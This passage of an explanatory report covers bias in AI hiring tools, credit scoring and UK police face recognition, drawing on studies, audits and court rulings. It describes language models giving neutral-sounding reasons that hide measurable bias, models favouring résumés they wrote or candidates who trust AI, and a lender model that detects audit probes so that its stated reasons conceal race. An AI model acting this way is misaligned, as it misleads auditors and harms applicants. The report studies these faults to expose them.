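Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) discuss two other recent cases in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* and note that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether the employer used AI.

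### Changing the name on a résumé

When records are missing, researchers can create their own. In a paired-input test like the one on emergency records, they send the same résumé twice under different names, such as one more common among Black Americans and one more common among White Americans. Economists first used this method on human employers, and researchers can repeat it thousands of times with a language model.

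*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that an earlier audit by Wilson and Caliskan found that AI models preferred résumés with White-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. Black men fared worst. The 85% figure measures how often the models favoured White names, but not by how much.

Other researchers had found little bias in chatbots, or had found that a simple instruction to ignore race and gender removed it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held in conditions closer to a real employer's. They gave models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness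 principles.

The models showed little bias when given a bare prompt. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates for otherwise identical résumés differed by up to 12 percentage points. Any bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

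This is the opposite of what Wilson and Caliskan found, and for race it is also the opposite of what Mobley alleges. Wilson and Caliskan tested retrieval models, which rank documents by how well they match a query, while Karvonen and Marks asked chatbots for a yes or no. So an employer cannot assume that its tool has a bias reported in a study, or that a tool which passed the vendor's test will pass with the employer's own instructions. Karvonen and Marks cite a larger study that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1% to 2%, and another study that found a bias against men. The size of the gap therefore seems to vary a lot with the set-up, and the 12-point gap was the largest Karvonen and Marks saw, not a typical one.

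Removing names does not solve the problem either. In another test, the researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The models became biased here too, but the gap shrank when the researchers edited out the models' internal representation of race. This suggests that race was at least part of the cause, although a college might also signal other things, such as prestige.

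### Reasoning that omits the bias

In some runs, the models had to explain their reasoning briefly before answering. Karvonen and Marks found that an employer would not catch bias by reading these explanations, since the models gave neutral-sounding justifications for decisions that were measurably biased.

A recruiter can easily miss this bias. Suppose a model rejects a candidate because he has "limited leadership experience". The recruiter checks the résumé and finds that he has led only one small team. She cannot see that the same model accepted an identical résumé under another name, with an explanation that cited the candidate's technical depth. Both explanations fit the résumé, so the bias shows only when someone compares them.

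Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. As a language model reads a text, it turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for many short texts about, for instance, men and women, and averaged them for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the model's internal space that tracks gender. After some rescaling, they call this direction u. The product v·u then measures how far a set of activations v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The edit moves every résumé to that midpoint:

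edited v = v − (v·u − b)u

If texts about men average 2 on this scale and texts about women average 6, the midpoint b is 4. Résumés at 5.5 and 1.8 would both move to 4. The rest of the activations don't change, so the model can still use information about the candidate's skills.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It worked on real résumés even though the directions came from an artificial set of short texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percentage point for two of the open models and by 1 to 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models. Deleting the direction, instead of moving everyone to the midpoint, had left some models unable to give valid answers.

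The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model would have to ask the vendor to make it. Someone also has to know which trait to neutralise, because an edit for race and gender is not designed to remove a bias against older applicants.

### Recruiters who follow biased advice

Workday's main defence is that people make the decisions. Whether this protects applicants depends on how those people respond to biased recommendations. In the experiments with planted errors, doctors often accepted wrong recommendations. Hiring reviewers have even less to check a recommendation against, because no later test result will prove them wrong.

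*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington, examined how biased AI advice affects hiring decisions. In the study, 528 people chose among candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. The suitable candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations suggested they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose the groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

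The 90% figure probably overstates how often a recruiter would follow bad advice about an obviously weaker candidate. When two candidates are equally good, a participant has no particular reason to reject the AI's choice. But many candidates on a shortlist are nearly equal, and a small bias in the AI's recommendations can decide many of these close calls without any single choice looking wrong.

Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This gain is modest, and the safeguard depends on each recruiter's attention. An employer could instead compare many shortlists to see whether the AI keeps favouring the same group, much as a hospital can check its risk scores.

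### Biases that a check by race or sex would miss

Applicants now often write their résumés with a language model, and employers may use one to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) compared résumés written by people with versions produced by several models, controlling for the quality of the content. The models consistently preferred résumés they had written, especially over those written by people.

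The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple measures aimed at the model's ability to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half. The size of this bias in practice is unclear, because it depends on which models applicants and employers use, and many applicants edit the model's text.

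Self-preference is a systematic bias, but application forms don't record which chatbot applicants used, and the pattern will appear only if someone thinks to group applicants that way. Similarly, tool C's misses fell on the costliest patients, a pattern that appears only when patients are grouped by cost.

A candidate's opinion of AI is another trait that nobody records. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rewrote the opening paragraphs of 566 real résumés so that the candidate seemed either to trust AI or to be sceptical of it, without changing the qualifications. Another model then chose between the versions. The sceptical versions stressed verification, accountability and human oversight so that they wouldn't simply sound negative. Many employers want those qualities, so a model that marked candidates down for them would harm the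 employer as well as the applicant.

### The four-fifths ratio and Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, requires employers that rely on automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit's central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

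If a tool selects 25% of women and 30% of men, the ratio of the two rates is 25/30, or 0.83. If a second tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio is 0.67. Under a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a sign of possible adverse impact, so only the first tool passes. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

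The ratio ignores how many people applied. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and a tool selects 25% of the women and 30% of the men. The tool passes, although a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 80 tries. If only 20 women and 20 men apply and the tool selects four women (20%) and six men (30%), it fails, although a gap of two or more people would arise by chance over half the time.

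The same gap in selection rates can also pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on how selective the employer is. The largest gap that Karvonen and Marks found, 12 percentage points, gives a ratio of 0.71 if the rates are 30% and 42%, but 0.87 if they are 80% and 92%. An employer can pass at each stage of hiring and still fail overall. If résumé screening and then video interview scoring each select 25% of women and 30% of men, each stage has a ratio of 0.83, but the employer selects 6.25% of women and 9% of men overall, a ratio of 0.69.

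Averages can hide opposite errors. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for engineering jobs, and the same numbers apply for nursing jobs. For engineering jobs, the tool selects 10% of the women and 30% of the men, and for nursing jobs it does the reverse. The combined rates are both 20%, so the ratio between them is 1.0. This can happen in the city's audits because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool.

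The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that selected people by lottery would score close to 1.0, and so would one that chose the best men and the worst women at the same rate.

The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of these, but not age or disability, so a tool with the age bias that Mobley alleges could have an audit that shows no disparities. The audits could also miss self-preference. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of applicants who used its own model and 20% of the others. If half of each sex used the model, 25% of women and 25% of men are shortlisted, and the ratio between the two rates is 1.0. Even if 70% of men and only 30% of women used it, the rates would be 27% and 23%, and the ratio of 0.85 would still pass.

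Enforcement has been weak as well. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but somebody has to detect the violation first. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

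The department relied mainly on complaints from the public. Complaints can work against a shop that overcharges, because the customer has a receipt. Applicants who know that an employer uses such a tool can complain that the employer has not published an audit, but they cannot tell from a rejection email that the tool ranked them too low.

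## Credit scoring and the reasons given for refusal

A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant its main reasons, whereas a rejected job applicant often learns nothing about why they failed. The lender's reasons can help a loan applicant find a mistake in their records. They help less if the score is less precise for people like the applicant, or if one of its inputs is a proxy for race.

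### How noise can shut out one group

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to default, meaning to fall seriously behind on a debt. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted risk is 8% or less. Among 100 applicants with long credit histories, half have a true risk of 2% and half have a true risk of 20%. The score separates the two groups, and the lender approves the 50 low-risk applicants. Another 100 applicants have the same mix of risks but short credit histories, so the score cannot separate them. It assigns them all the average risk, 11%, and the lender refuses all 100.

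The score is calibrated for the second group, because about 11% of those applicants would default. Within that group its errors are noise that averages out, since the score is 9 points too high for the safe half and 9 points too low for the risky half. But the first group has no such errors, and 50 safe people in the second group are refused a loan that they would have got with a longer history. With a cut-off of 12%, the same errors would have led the lender to approve all 100 people in the second group, so they do most harm to a group whose average applicant falls short of the lender's standard.

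Adjusting the score's average does not help. If the lender subtracts 4 percentage points from every predicted risk in the second group, all 100 applicants move to 7% and get a loan, including the 50 with a true risk of 20%. The adjustment moves safe and risky applicants together because it contains no information about which applicants are safe.

### What a lender cannot learn from its own loans

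To find out whether real scores have this fault, someone has to know whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 30 of those borrowers default (5%). If 120 of the 400 refused applicants would also have defaulted (30%), the refusals were mostly sensible. If only 20 would have defaulted (5%), the refused applicants were no riskier than the approved ones, and the lender turned away 380 good borrowers. In both cases the lender's records show 600 loans and 30 defaults, so retraining the model on those loans would not reveal which case is true.

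*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that neutral-looking algorithms had produced racial and gender disparities, but it could test only loan prices, not approvals. An audit of prices alone would miss a lender that refused minority applicants at random and charged fair rates to the rest.

Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found two ways around the problem for US mortgages, using anonymised credit records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. The first was to look at applicants' other debts. More than 90% of mortgage applicants had at least one other loan or credit card, so the researchers could check whether a refused applicant fell 90 days behind on one of those within two years. Among approved applicants, this measure was closely related to mortgage default. It is still a substitute for observing mortgage default directly, because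 someone who keeps up with a car loan might not manage a mortgage.

The second way uses the timing of bank examinations. Regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would have narrowly refused at another time. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the default rate among these marginal borrowers is about 30%.

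### Why thin files make scores less precise

Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Its AUROC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

One possible cause was that the model fitted the majority well and everyone else poorly. To check, the researchers trained their own models on data from about 365,000 applicants. They tried building a separate model for each group and giving the smaller group extra weight, but the gap barely changed.

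Differences in credit files explained more of the gap in precision. The score's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. A late payment on someone's only card might be due to a lost bill or a lost job, and a record of a dozen accounts would probably show which. Scores were also less informative for people with a serious past default. These differences accounted for roughly half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people with clean files, for whom the score has to predict a first default. Minority consumers in this group may have less stable incomes, which credit files don't record. Adding data on payday loans did not reduce the gap.

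More training examples would probably fix the hypothetical tool at Northside, but they would help little here because the missing information is about the applicant himself.

### From noise to refusals

A less precise score leads to more refusals because a sensible lender gives it less weight. Blattner and Nelson's model of lending combines the credit score with the lender's other information, but the principle is easier to see with the score alone:

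best estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

Here the spread is the standard deviation of applicants' true creditworthiness, and the noise is the standard deviation of the score's errors. Suppose the average is 600, the spread is 50, and the lender approves applicants whose estimated creditworthiness is at least 640. An applicant scores 680. If the noise is 25, w is 0.8, the estimate is 664 and the lender approves the loan. If the noise is 55, w falls to about 0.45, the estimate is 636 and the lender refuses it. I chose 55 because it is 2.2 times 25, and Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise is larger by that factor for minority applicants.

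In their data, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. The researchers simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for both groups and applicants' true risks were unchanged. The minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from applicants who would have been approved had lenders known their true risk.

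For low-income applicants, approvals rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also identified risky applicants whom lenders had been approving. The paper's main claim, that equal precision would halve the disparities, therefore matches its result for minority approvals but not for low-income ones. Both figures depend on a simplified model with perfectly competitive lenders, and the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses.

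A test for prejudiced lending would not have detected the problem. Among borrowers who were only just approved, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted, which gives no sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard. The problem may also reinforce itself, because people who are refused a loan can't use it to build a longer credit history.

### Turning a score into reasons

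The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under the regulation's official commentary, four reasons are usually enough, and lenders may choose how to select them.

With a simple scorecard, each fact about the applicant earns a fixed number of points, so the lender can see which facts lost the applicant the most. In a complex model, the effect of one fact can depend on another. A common way to measure each fact's contribution to the score is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The lender starts with a comparison applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in score from each fact.

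Suppose the cut-off is 640 and the comparison applicant, a typical approved borrower, scores 660. High card balances alone would lower that score by 20 points and a short credit history alone by 10, but the two together lower it by 60. If the lender swaps in the balances first, they cost 20 points, and if it swaps them in second, they cost 50. The average is 35. The same calculation gives 25 for the short history. If the other details do not interact, the full account might look like this:

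| Detail of the application | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| High card balances | −35 |
| Short credit history | −25 |
| High default rate at the applicant's college | −18 |
| Several recent loan applications | −6 |
| Good income | +14 |
| Total | −70 |

The applicant scores 590, and the lender can list the four negative details as its reasons. But the list does not show him what to change. Paying off his cards would add 35 points and also remove the 15-point penalty for the combination, which would bring him exactly to the cut-off of 640. The list also depends on whom the lender compares him with. If it compared him with all its applicants, and their histories were typically as short as his, his short history would no longer be listed.

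Even when the short history appears among the reasons, it might mean either that people with short histories default more often or that the score does not reliably measure this applicant's risk. In the second case, he might do better by offering other evidence. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, wrongful refusals fell more heavily on disadvantaged applicants when lenders used only the credit score than when they also used other information.

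### Accurate reasons, proxies and wrong reasons

The college's default rate is a true reason for refusal in this example because it lowered the score. But suppose 60% of Black applicants and 30% of White applicants attended colleges with high default rates. The penalty would then lower Black applicants' scores by an average of 10.8 points and White applicants' scores by 5.4. Even if every refusal letter were accurate, someone would have to compare the scores of many applicants to find this difference.

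The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out a settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model included the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects.

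The state also alleged that some of Earnest's stated reasons were wrong. Employees who refused an application by hand chose reasons from a drop-down menu, but the menu left out some of the educational variables that the models used. When the true reason was missing, an employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. If that model didn't produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, but couldn't see how it had reached that decision.

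Earnest denied the allegations and any breach of the law, but agreed to pay $2.5 million and to test its models for unfair outcomes every year, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). It must also keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision and the repayment history of the loans it makes. An auditor could use these to check the stated reasons against the model, but the records would contain no repayment history for the people Earnest refused.

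A dishonest lender could also disguise its reasons. Methods that estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision usually feed the model altered copies of an application, and some of these describe impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history. A developer could build a model that detects the unrealistic copies and scores them by a rule that ignores race, while scoring real applicants by race. The calculated reasons would then appear not to involve race. An auditor who compared decisions on realistic pairs of applications would be more likely to find the bias. Language models can give misleading reasons even when nobody designs them to, as their written reasons for rejecting résumés left out measurable bias.

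### US rules after the 2026 change

US lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, but the federal regulator no longer accepts one of the main legal grounds for challenging unequal lending outcomes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a new version of Regulation B on 22 April 2026, effective from 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) lists three major changes, and the duty to give reasons is not among them. In the most important change, the CFPB removes the "effects test" for disparate impact and declares that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims.

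The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which links its removal to the 2025 executive order against disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) treats it as an open question whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the act.

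The change would probably weaken a claim like the one about college default rates, because Massachusetts relied partly on the federal act. It should not affect a claim about inaccurate reasons. Borrowers still have the requirement that each refusal letter give accurate reasons, but the CFPB has given up the safeguard based on patterns across applicants. States can still bring cases under their own consumer protection laws.

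### The European rulings on credit scores

EU data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this right to credit scores in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, refuse or end a contract. The ruling leaves credit agencies little room to argue that they only supply a score and that the lender decides, much as Workday argues that employers decide.

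The SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much people may learn about their scores. That question came up in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), in which a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the explanation given to the customer must enable them to understand and challenge the decision.

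The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied, but it does not have to disclose the algorithm, which would be of little use to most customers. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, these can be presented in a closed proceeding, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. One practical way to meet the standard would be to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. The applicant in the example would learn that paying off his cards would take him to the cut-off.

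Such an explanation can show an applicant that his score counted someone else's old debt. But both rulings cover only what a person may learn about his own score. To detect a proxy or a less precise score, he would need figures for other applicants, which the rulings do not give him.

### Language models as loan underwriters

A paired-input test needs no repayment records, so it avoids the problem of missing outcomes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on eight language models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, using real mortgage applications but varying the applicant's race and credit score. The researchers do not expect banks to use general-purpose models directly for this task, but they see the study as a warning for other financial uses.

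On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than White applicants did to have the same chance of approval. With GPT-4 Turbo, the study's main model, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average scores and 13.3 for those with low scores. These applications stated the applicant's race, which real ones might not, but disparities also appeared when only a name or a city suggested it.

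Bowen and colleagues also checked real loans and found no significant difference in late payment between Black and White borrowers, so the models' harsher treatment had no apparent basis in repayment. The check covered only approved loans.

When the researchers told the model to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the gap in recommended interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. The instruction is easy to add, but a lender would have to confirm that it works with its own prompts, since similar warnings failed in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring tests. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) also reports significant gaps between simulated mortgage applicants who differed only in race.

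A newer test, reported in Tripathy and Buckmann's *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), found no such gap. It gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was more common among Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It treated the two applicants differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, so any true gap on applications like these is probably below one percentage point. Two other open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, also treated the groups equally.

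The two studies used different models and different applications, so these results do not show that language models in general have become fairer. All the models Tripathy and Buckmann tested as underwriters were also fairly small and date from 2025 or earlier.

Like Karvonen and Marks, Tripathy and Buckmann then calculated the average difference between a model's activations for the two sets of names, but they added it to the activations instead of removing it. When they shifted the activations for 32 approved applications with White names towards the pattern for Black names, Gemma 3 refused almost all of them at the strongest setting. Shifting refused applications with Black names towards the pattern for White names had little effect. Adding differences between names from the same racial group also changed decisions much less, which suggests that the effect came from race and not just from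 a change of name. In Qwen2.5, applications with Black names were more sensitive to these shifts.

The researchers conclude that testing a model's decisions alone is not enough. Their evidence is suggestive, but the strongest push was 40 times the natural difference, and without any push the models' decisions were equal. The experiment therefore shows that these models hold information about race that could change a decision, but not that it does so in ordinary use. A different prompt or later training might cause that information to affect decisions.

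## Face recognition and weapon detection in security screening

Security staff look for people and objects that rarely appear, whereas employers and lenders reject many of the people they assess. When the target is that rare, even a fairly accurate system raises mostly false alarms, and somebody has to check each one.

### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

Suppose a camera system screens 100,000 people, one of whom is on a list of wanted people. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.1%. The expected number of correct alerts is 0.9, and the expected number of false ones is 99,999 × 0.001, or about 100. If p is the share of people who are true matches, then:

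share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

With p at 1 in 100,000, the result is 0.9%, or about one correct alert in 112. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, since one alert in 101 would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving ten false alerts and making about one alert in 12 correct.

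A guard who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time, and after weeks of false alarms she may start to do so. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the guard also missed 30% of the true matches among her alerts, the sensitivity of the system and the guard together would fall from 90% to 63%.

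She can also make the opposite mistake and trust a false alert, which is a form of automation bias. If she wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alerts, she would send officers after five innocent people and, on average, 0.63 wanted people.

### Searches of stored images and the matching threshold

UK police mainly use face recognition in two ways. Live cameras compare people in the street with a watchlist. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's software.

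The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring ones, usually leaving out any below a matching threshold. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested how the threshold affects errors. The algorithm, made by the German firm Cognitec, searched about 180,000 photographs for matches to pictures of 401 volunteers. The photographs were split evenly by sex and between Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches the database held another picture of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

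| Matching threshold | Missed the right person, when in the database | Returned a false match, when the person was not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

A higher threshold discards weaker resemblances. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 removed more than 90% of the false matches and less than 1% of the true ones. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 removed the few remaining false matches but lost another 5.5% of the true ones.

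A threshold of 0.85 looks like an easy compromise on these figures, which come from volunteers' pictures that were mostly sharp and well lit. The right person will probably score lower in a blurred CCTV frame, so police would miss more true matches at any given threshold.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one used in the test. If each stranger's photograph had a 1 in 10 million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a search of 180,000 photographs would have a 1.8% chance of returning at least one false match, and a search of 19 million would have an 85% chance. Real comparisons are not independent, but the test probably still understates how often the national database returns a false match at the same threshold.

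### False matches by ethnic group

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of White volunteers' pictures, 4.0% of Asian volunteers' and 5.5% of Black volunteers'. Almost all the false matches for Black volunteers involved women. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a difference that an audit by ethnicity alone would have missed.

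Critics often express the disparity as a ratio. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary, repeats a claim that false matches are 100 times more likely for Asian faces than for White ones at certain settings. This ratio comes from false match rates of 4.0% and 0.04%. But the White figure amounts to about one false match, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower. The ratio also shrinks as more people are affected. At a setting of 0.70, Black volunteers' pictures returned a false match about four times as often as White volunteers', but the gap between the two groups had widened from 5 percentage points to 39.

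A false match harms somebody in the database and does no direct harm to the person in the CCTV picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group. To estimate who would be falsely matched, the laboratory reweighted its results to reflect the mix of people police arrest. White men made up 69% of those arrests but 29% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70, while Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false matches.

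At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but a different disparity appeared in how often it found volunteers who were in the database: 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

The Home Office says that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) would disclose the threshold police use. But the Home Office does say that, at the operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are plain.

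### How police responded to a higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained the council's documents, say the reversal came the month after the increase. But according to an inspection report summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the NPCC announced the higher threshold and lowered it again within November 2024.

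The police had a reasonable concern, since a lost lead may leave a burglar or rapist unidentified. But many of the lost leads probably pointed to the wrong person. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures, obtained by a former Metropolitan Police detective, which show that face recognition software identified 2,126 of the force's 17,760 pictures of unknown suspects in a year, or 12%. In Scotland, about 2% of 4,006 searches in 2023–24 led to a positive match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. These searches are not the ones behind the 56%, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that most of the potential matches were correct.

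To choose a threshold sensibly, the NPCC would need to know how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. The inspectors later found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to their investigations.

The data protection regulator was not told either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. DIGIT reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

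### New software and weak human checks

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the French firm Idemia. The department says independent tests showed no significant differences between groups at some settings. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would be restricted to those settings. Wilding and Boffey reported that the new algorithm should be in operation in 2026. By November 2026, the government was planning to make it available in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The plan also includes a new law and an independent body that could pause deployments.

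Until then, the main safeguard is human review. A trained operator checks the software's suggestions and passes any apparent match to an investigator, who should look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office stresses that the software makes no decisions and that police treat its results as intelligence, not evidence. The National Physical Laboratory did not test this review.

In 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a facial recognition match (*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*). LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. In a separate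 Home Office survey, about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match met the legal standard for identification evidence. Only 13% of eligible database users responded, so the true share could be quite different.

Audits might have revealed such problems, but many forces did not complete them. Each force must check 1% of its face search records. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent incomplete returns or none.

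The NPCC's lead for the database, Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, told LBC that work was already under way to strengthen training, monitoring and oversight. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, objected that police were still using the algorithm at biased settings. That month, the Information Commissioner's Office published an audit of the Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the audit's three urgent recommendations all concerned searches of stored images.

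### Live cameras in the street

Live cameras attract more public controversy, but by the Metropolitan Police's figures, a much larger share of their alerts is correct than the example of rare threats would suggest. In the year to September 2025, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts were correct and officers made 962 arrests, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, about 300 times lower than in the example.

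Wanted people were also more common among the faces scanned. At that false alert rate, ten false alerts imply roughly 3.3 million faces, so about one face in 1,600 set off a correct alert. If only one in 100,000 had done so, there would have been just 33 correct alerts alongside the same ten false ones. A force that uses the same cameras where few wanted people pass should expect a larger share of its alerts to be false.

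These figures do not show how many wanted people the cameras missed. University of Cambridge researchers measured this for Essex Police by sending paid actors past its cameras. The system correctly identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, though false identifications were extremely rare. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the same supplier's software correctly identified 89%. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports both results. Street conditions probably explain much of the gap.

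Essex Police said it would set its system's threshold to "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but that figure came from a test of another company's software. Different algorithms score on different scales, so the test did not show whether that threshold would treat groups equally on Essex's system.

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments in 2025 after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. The Cambridge study found that the system was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than others. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the laboratory's own test found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. A higher rate of correct matches is not itself an error, but it makes wanted people who are Black more likely to be caught than other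 wanted people.

### Wrongful arrests after a face match

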